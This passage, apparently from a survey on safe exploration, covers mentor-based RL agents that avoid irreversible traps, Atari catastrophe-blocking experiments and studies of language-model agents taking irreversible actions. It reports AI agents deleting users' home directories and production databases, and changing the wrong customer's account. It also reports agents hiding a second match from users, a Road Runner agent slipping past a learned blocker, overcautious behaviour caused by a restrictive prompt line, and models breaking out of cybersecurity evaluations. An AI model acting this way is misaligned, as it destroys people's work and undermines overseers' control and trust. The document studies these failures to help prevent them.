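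The agent has a strong inductive bias, although Plaut and colleagues describe it as having no prior knowledge of the environment. It knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and this set must be limited enough to learn from examples. For the least restrictive kind of set, the environment also must not concentrate too much probability on a few states. Above all, the distance measure has to reflect danger. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, two spots with very different risks could be nearly the same by a measure based on size alone, and the agent would not ask for help. Plaut and colleagues note that without local generalisation, no algorithm can reliably avoid catastrophe, even if the mentor's policy comes from a simple set. They also acknowledge that recognising unfamiliar situations perfectly remains a major open problem.

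The mentor can be far from optimal, but a worse mentor gives a weaker guarantee. If the mentor enters a trap in half of all runs, the agent may too. Kosoy's agent and Mentee observe rewards and can use them to improve on a mediocre mentor. Plaut and colleagues' agent never sees a reward, so it cannot discover that the mentor was wrong.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

An agent can also protect itself by giving bad possibilities more weight than its beliefs alone would justify. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) define an agent that lists world models from most to least probable until their combined posterior probability exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

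In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a known option worth 0.6 per step and a door it cannot come back through. If the door is good with probability 0.7, a Bayes-optimal agent opens it. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.95$ stays out, because it has to include the model in which the door is bad, and its worst case for opening the door is then 0. It would open the door only if the probability that the door is good rose above 0.95. It would then drop the bad model and ignore the remaining risk of almost 5%. The value of $\beta$ therefore determines how improbable a danger must be before the agent disregards it.

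Too much pessimism is also a problem. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in 2003, in which planning for the worst outcome did more harm than good. They also note that earlier worst-case planning methods needed roughly accurate probabilities for every state. An agent could get those only by visiting the states it was supposed to avoid.

The pessimistic agent would hardly explore on its own, so it also has a mentor. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, it draws one model of the world and one of the mentor from its posterior, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

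As with Mentee, the agent's value in the limit is at least the mentor's from wherever the agent has ended up, and the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter add a guarantee that covers the agent's whole life. For any event that a program can recognise within chosen limits on its computing resources, an agent with a suitable set of models and a high enough $\beta$ will, with probability at least $1-\delta$, never be the first to cause that event. The designers do not have to specify the event, or even to have thought of it.

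This can work for the same reason as the dogmatic prior. One possible model matches the true world until the event first happens, then gives a reward of 0 from then on. Until the event happens, no observation can make this model less likely relative to the true one, so it stays on the agent's list if $\beta$ is high enough. Any action that would certainly cause the event at once then has a worst-case value of 0, and if no other action has a higher worst-case value, the agent asks the mentor. The same threat could paralyse AIXI, which has no mentor to ask, but it makes this agent safer.

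However, $\beta$ may have to be extremely close to 1. If that model has a prior weight of $w$, it stays on the list with probability at least $1-\delta$ when $\beta$ is at least $1 - \delta w$. If $w$ is one in a billion and $\delta = 0.01$, the agent can disregard models only if their combined probability is below one in 100 billion. It may then need to keep asking its mentor for a very long time, and the theorems give no upper bound on how long.

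The guarantee does not depend on a measure of similarity or on the number of states, but the prior must include the true world and the mentor's policy. A mistake by the mentor also weakens the protection, because once the mentor has caused an event, it is no longer unprecedented and the agent may cause it again. Cohen and Hutter allow such general environments that the posterior may be impossible to calculate in a reasonable time, so a practical agent would need approximations, and the proof might not apply to them.

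The table compares the methods.

| Method | Inductive bias | Guarantee | Relative to | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Safety changes gradually, and the agent knows where actions lead | Probably visits no unsafe state, and maps the safe region in finite time | The largest region any algorithm could certify from the same start | Safety changes faster than assumed; there are too many states to measure |
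| Expanding safety envelope | Each hypothesis lists its safe actions | No regret bound, but a check in advance shows whether the procedure gets stuck | The best policy | The true hypothesis is missing or its list is wrong |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | A finite list of hypotheses, and a mentor who avoids all traps | Bounds on regret and delegations, useful only for long horizons | The best policy | The agent copies a risky action; the list of hypotheses is long |
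| Mentee | A prior that includes the true world and the mentor's policy | In the limit, at least the mentor's value and ever fewer questions | The mentor, from the agent's current position | The agent generalises badly when it acts alone; the mentor enters a trap |
| Asking in unfamiliar states | The mentor's action in one state is nearly as safe in similar states | Regret per step and share of questions go to zero at a known rate | The mentor, from the same start | The distance measure misses a danger; the mentor errs; states have many dimensions |
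| Pessimistic agent | A prior that includes the true world and the mentor's policy, with a high $\beta$ | Probably never the first to cause a given event; in the limit, at least the mentor's value | The mentor, from the agent's current position | The mentor sets a bad precedent; the calculation is too hard |

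## Do trained agents fall into traps in practice?

Most trained agents have no mentor and no guarantee against traps, and it is rarely clear from ordinary training whether they need them. Because games restart, researchers usually judge a game-playing agent by the score of its final policy, which doesn't reflect how many times the agent died during training.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) defined one outcome in each of three Atari games as a catastrophe: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Agents trained in the ordinary way caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

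The agents in Pong and Space Invaders fell into traps for different reasons. In Pong, the score gives agents no reason to avoid the bottom of the screen, so the reward did not count the loss. In Space Invaders, the score does give agents a reason to spare the barriers, but they never became good enough to learn it. An agent can also know about a danger and fail to act on that knowledge. Telling these cases apart matters because more information about a danger will not help an agent whose reward leaves out the loss.

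### Disasters that agents forget

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that DQN agents keep making the same costly mistake instead of stopping after a few times. In their simplest test, Adventure Seeker, the agent stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. Each step takes it about a hundredth of the way across, and its reward is its height. If it passes either edge, it falls and the episode ends. A good policy is to move right until some point near the top, and to move left whenever the agent is past that point.

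The DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill. But a DQN trains on a store of past experience, and once the agent stopped falling, falls made up less and less of that store. The network then trained almost entirely on safe positions, where higher had always been better. Eventually the agent moved right from every position and fell. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN also settled into a constant failure rate.

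The cause is partly the network's inductive bias. An agent that kept a separate table entry for each position would remember the edge, because nothing it learned elsewhere would change that entry. A network applies what it learns in one position to others, which usually saves data, but here it overwrote the agent's knowledge of the edge, which was all that kept it alive.

Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which predicts whether a disaster will follow within a few steps. The agent stores every state that led to a disaster, and half of the fear model's training examples come from those states. The agent lowers its value estimates in proportion to the predicted danger. On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying disasters more often when training the original network did not help.

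The warning also has to come early enough. In Cart-Pole, some fear models warned only in the last five moves before a fall, when the agent could no longer save the pole, and those training runs had many failures. In the game Seaquest, the fear model raised the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to sacrifice lives for more points. If so, the problem was the reward, which outweighed the fear model's penalty.

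A fear model learns only from disasters that have already happened, so it cannot protect an agent from the first one.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent every disaster, including the first. A person watched a slowed-down game, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and penalized the agent for the attempt. After about four and a half hours, a network called the Blocker, trained on the person's decisions, took over. In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, it cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

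For comparison, the researchers penalized other agents for entering the forbidden zone without blocking them. In Pong, these agents never stopped entering it, even though the penalty was larger than anything an agent could win in a game. To find out why, the researchers counted how often a blocked agent tried to enter the zone after long training.

| Agent | Attempts per 100 games, still learning | Attempts per 100 games, learning switched off |
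|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions at random from its policy | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Always takes its most probable action | 7.9 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the network was still learning, so the main cause was forgetting. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a forbidden action kept varying between one in a billion and 30%.

The Road Runner agents died for a different reason. Dying at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of the first level, where an agent can earn more points than on the harder second level. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for its pursuer, in a position that the Blocker did not classify as dangerous. The Blocker missed these deaths, so the agent received no penalty for them. Saunders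 and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's training data, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

Blocking takes a lot of human time. In Pong, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation. One observation in 166 showed a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 such examples, so collecting them took about four and a half hours. Once an agent has learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 shows a catastrophe, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. A better prior about danger therefore makes an agent's overseer harder to train, because the agent produces fewer catastrophes for the overseer to learn from.

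*Look Before You Leap* (2021) hid the penalty for hitting obstacles and sometimes started the agent next to one, so that the agent would keep making plenty of mistakes for a person to label. Labelling took three to five hours on simple simulated tasks. Saunders and colleagues estimated that it would take at least a year for a larger game such as Montezuma's Revenge. They had also chosen only catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment, which excludes most positions where the fatal error came much earlier.

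### When nobody resets the environment

At 0.0001 deaths per frame, a Road Runner agent that could not restart would have a 50% chance of dying within about 6,900 frames. The Pong agent that attempted 1.2 catastrophes per 100 games would, without a Blocker, have a 50% chance of causing one within about 58 games. That agent had already mastered the game, so more practice would not have helped.

Designers without a mentor for an agent can let it make its mistakes in a simulator and then deploy the trained policy in the world. Saunders and colleagues object that nobody can simulate people accurately enough for many tasks. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations that its laboratory did not include. The laboratory may also fail to contain the damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in the company's cybersecurity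 evaluations broke out and compromised another company's systems.

### Language-model agents and irreversible steps

Language-model agents now do much of their work in environments that can't be reset, such as a customer's account or a programmer's computer. Unlike Atari agents, they start with a prior learned from text that includes many warnings that a deleted file may be gone for good, so they don't need to delete one to learn this. But they often lack knowledge of the particular case, such as which of two bookings a command will cancel.

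*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle this in 16 similar tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations fit that name. The agent can search, open a record and cancel, but it cannot undo a cancellation. The researchers varied what the search revealed, and the table shows how often agents went ahead with the irreversible action. The newest models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

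| What the search shows | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, and a tool description that mentions the limit | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first of two, and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

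When the search gives no sign of the second reservation, the agent doesn't know it exists. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent's lookups return the same results whether there is one record or two, it must act before asking a question equally often in both cases. This is the Heaven or Hell problem with an ordinary user in place of the mentor.

Their standard requires an agent to check for duplicates or ask, however rare duplicates are, which is stricter than good decision-making needs. Suppose one name in 1,000 belongs to two customers and the first match is wrong half the time. An agent that never asks makes one mistake in 2,000 requests, so asking every time is worthwhile only if a wrong cancellation is worse than asking 2,000 questions. But once a count shows two matches, the chance of cancelling the wrong one is about a half, and asking one question is only a small inconvenience.

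After seeing the count, 23 of the 36 earlier agents still acted in more than half of their attempts, even though most agents could report the count correctly when the researchers asked separately, and many mentioned it in their reasoning. Agents could find the second record with one more search. Those that opened it rarely went on to cancel, while about three quarters of the attempts that left it unopened ended in a cancellation. Because the agents chose whether to open it, this comparison does not prove that opening it made them careful. Comparing agents shown a count with agents shown a full list gives better evidence, because the researchers chose which one each agent saw.

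The newest models opened the second record every time a count revealed it, and then never acted. An earlier model, gpt-oss-120b, behaved similarly when it reasoned more. At high reasoning effort it opened the second record in over 90% of attempts, up from under 10% at low effort, and cancelled in fewer than 5%. It still acted almost every time when there was only one record. A language model that stops exploring too soon when choosing among buttons loses some reward, but here it can cancel a stranger's flight.

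### Instructions, claims and permission

The 54% comes from a prompt that stated only the agent's role. Adding a line that limited the agent to what the user's words authorised reduced this to 9%. But the line also made most agents at least 20 percentage points less likely to act when there was only one record and acting was safe. When the search hid the second record, agents given this line acted about equally often whether there were one or two records, so the line made them more cautious without helping them recognise when caution was needed.

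A user's mistaken claim can alert an agent or mislead it. In one task from another set, the user asked the agent to delete a folder and said it was empty, although its record showed one item. The 27 agents that reliably deleted the folder when the claim was true did so in only 28% of attempts when it was false, compared with 67% when the user didn't make the claim. These agents apparently checked the user's claim against the folder's record.

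The agents were less careful with claims about other records. Among the 18 agents that acted reliably on a single record, the cancellation rate after a count of two reservations rose from 65% to 78% when users added to their cancellation request that there was only one. The rise was smaller across a wider group of 31 agents and could have been due to chance. The newest models never acted on a false claim that a record was empty.

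Making an action reversible did not make agents more open about ambiguity. Zhao and colleagues told 13 earlier agents that they could undo the action and gave them a tool to do so. Agents that had held back now acted more often. Of the 12 that acted after seeing the count, 11 told the user about the second match in no more than half of those attempts. A user who never hears about the second match won't ask the agent to undo the action, so a mistake can become permanent even though the agent could have undone it.

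An agent can also apply permission given for a harmless task to a dangerous one. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete a to-do file. The agent asks for confirmation, and the user tells it to go ahead and stop asking. The agent saves a note that this user prefers action without confirmation. A later task asks it to cancel an appointment that appears to be a duplicate, and it could compare the two records before doing so. The paper's title calls the general problem overgeneralising from benign interactions. This is the reverse of the hot stove effect, because the agent learns from a harmless experience to be less cautious.

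### Changing the wrong customer's account

Zhao and colleagues also tested agents in longer conversations, using tau-bench, a standard benchmark in which agents serve simulated shop customers. They added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks. The benchmark's lookup tool returns only the first match.

When the wrong customer came first, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's records or used the customer's payment method in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning whose account it was. They completed 10 to 12% of the tasks, compared with about 65% when there was one customer. Two of the newest models also changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five. These two had always opened the second record when a count showed there was one, but this tool gave no count.

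Better lookup tools prevented most of the harm. Agents changed the wrong account in 4 to 5% of conversations when the lookup returned both customers, compared with 12 to 13% with the original lookup, averaged over both orders of the two customers. Another version returned nothing until the user gave a matching street address, which by design ruled out changes to the wrong account if the user knew the address and told the truth. Agents using it completed 66.5% of the tasks, about as many as with a single customer.

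Asking the user helped only when the answer could tell the accounts apart. The two newest models made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about it. Ten of these changes followed an answer that could not have resolved the doubt, and none followed an answer that resolved it.

The researchers created these duplicates on purpose, so a quarter is not the rate in real shops. In their sample of published tools for agents, about two in five of the tools that cut their results short didn't indicate that more records existed. But nearly all of these tools return at least ten records, so two customers with the same name would normally both appear.

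### Deleted files

Agents can also do lasting damage to programmers' files. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the task. In response, OpenAI trained the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving them alone. This training gave the model both an incentive to preserve such edits and experience with them, so an improvement afterward wouldn't show which of the two the earlier models had lacked.

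OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores on a test that puts user changes where an agent is likely to overwrite them. A score of 1 would mean the agent never overwrote the changes.

| Model | Avoids overwriting | Avoids overwriting and completes the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

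The newer flagship, Sol, did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at preserving users' work. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful and trained GPT-5.6 to work without them, which may explain part of the difference. The models did better when a written policy specified which actions needed confirmation. For instance, all three GPT-5.6 models scored at least 0.98 on tests of whether they asked before making a financial transaction.

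The test is deliberately difficult, so its failure rates are much higher than those in ordinary use. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) cites OpenAI's preview of the card, which reports rates of destructive behaviour of 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5 in a simulation of internal use. If these are rates per task, a team that gives Sol 1,000 tasks has about a 17% chance of at least one destructive action, compared with 3% for GPT-5.5. Vaughan also quotes the card's explanation that Sol tends to assume an action is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. This assumption is an inductive bias, and it fails when users don't think to forbid something they should.

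Anthropic's models seem to have improved more steadily. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, part of an unofficial summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists failure rates on a test of destructive actions of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Another part of the summary, *Claude Code*, describes a harder test that restarted models in the middle of coding sessions chosen because they contained a destructive action. Opus 4.6 took a destructive action in 40 to 48% of cases, and Mythos Preview in roughly 15 to 25%. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the later Mythos 5 still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively while pursuing a user's goal. The two companies' tests differ, so one company's numbers can't be compared with the other's.

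Several users of GPT-5.6 Sol lost data in July 2026. The investor Matt Shumer asked for a cleanup of his Mac, and an agent deleted most of the files in his home directory before he stopped it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* quotes the developer Bruno Lemos as saying that Sol deleted his entire production database, the live one his software depended on. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot in which the agent said it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the database tables.

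Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent, on why the files were deleted. After "a handful of reports", OpenAI found that the problem usually began when the model tried to redefine `$HOME`, the setting that holds the location of a user's home directory, to point to a temporary folder. The model then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The agent probably didn't need to learn that deleting someone's home directory is harmful. It was wrong about which directory the command would delete, much as the agents in the shop were wrong about whose account they had opened. But it could have displayed the path before deleting anything, which would have taken very little effort compared with the possible loss.

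Most of these users had turned off the sandbox that normally lets OpenAI's coding agent change files only inside the current project. Shumer and Lemos had both given it full access. In the sandbox, the same wrong command could still have destroyed work in the project, but it could not have affected the rest of the computer.
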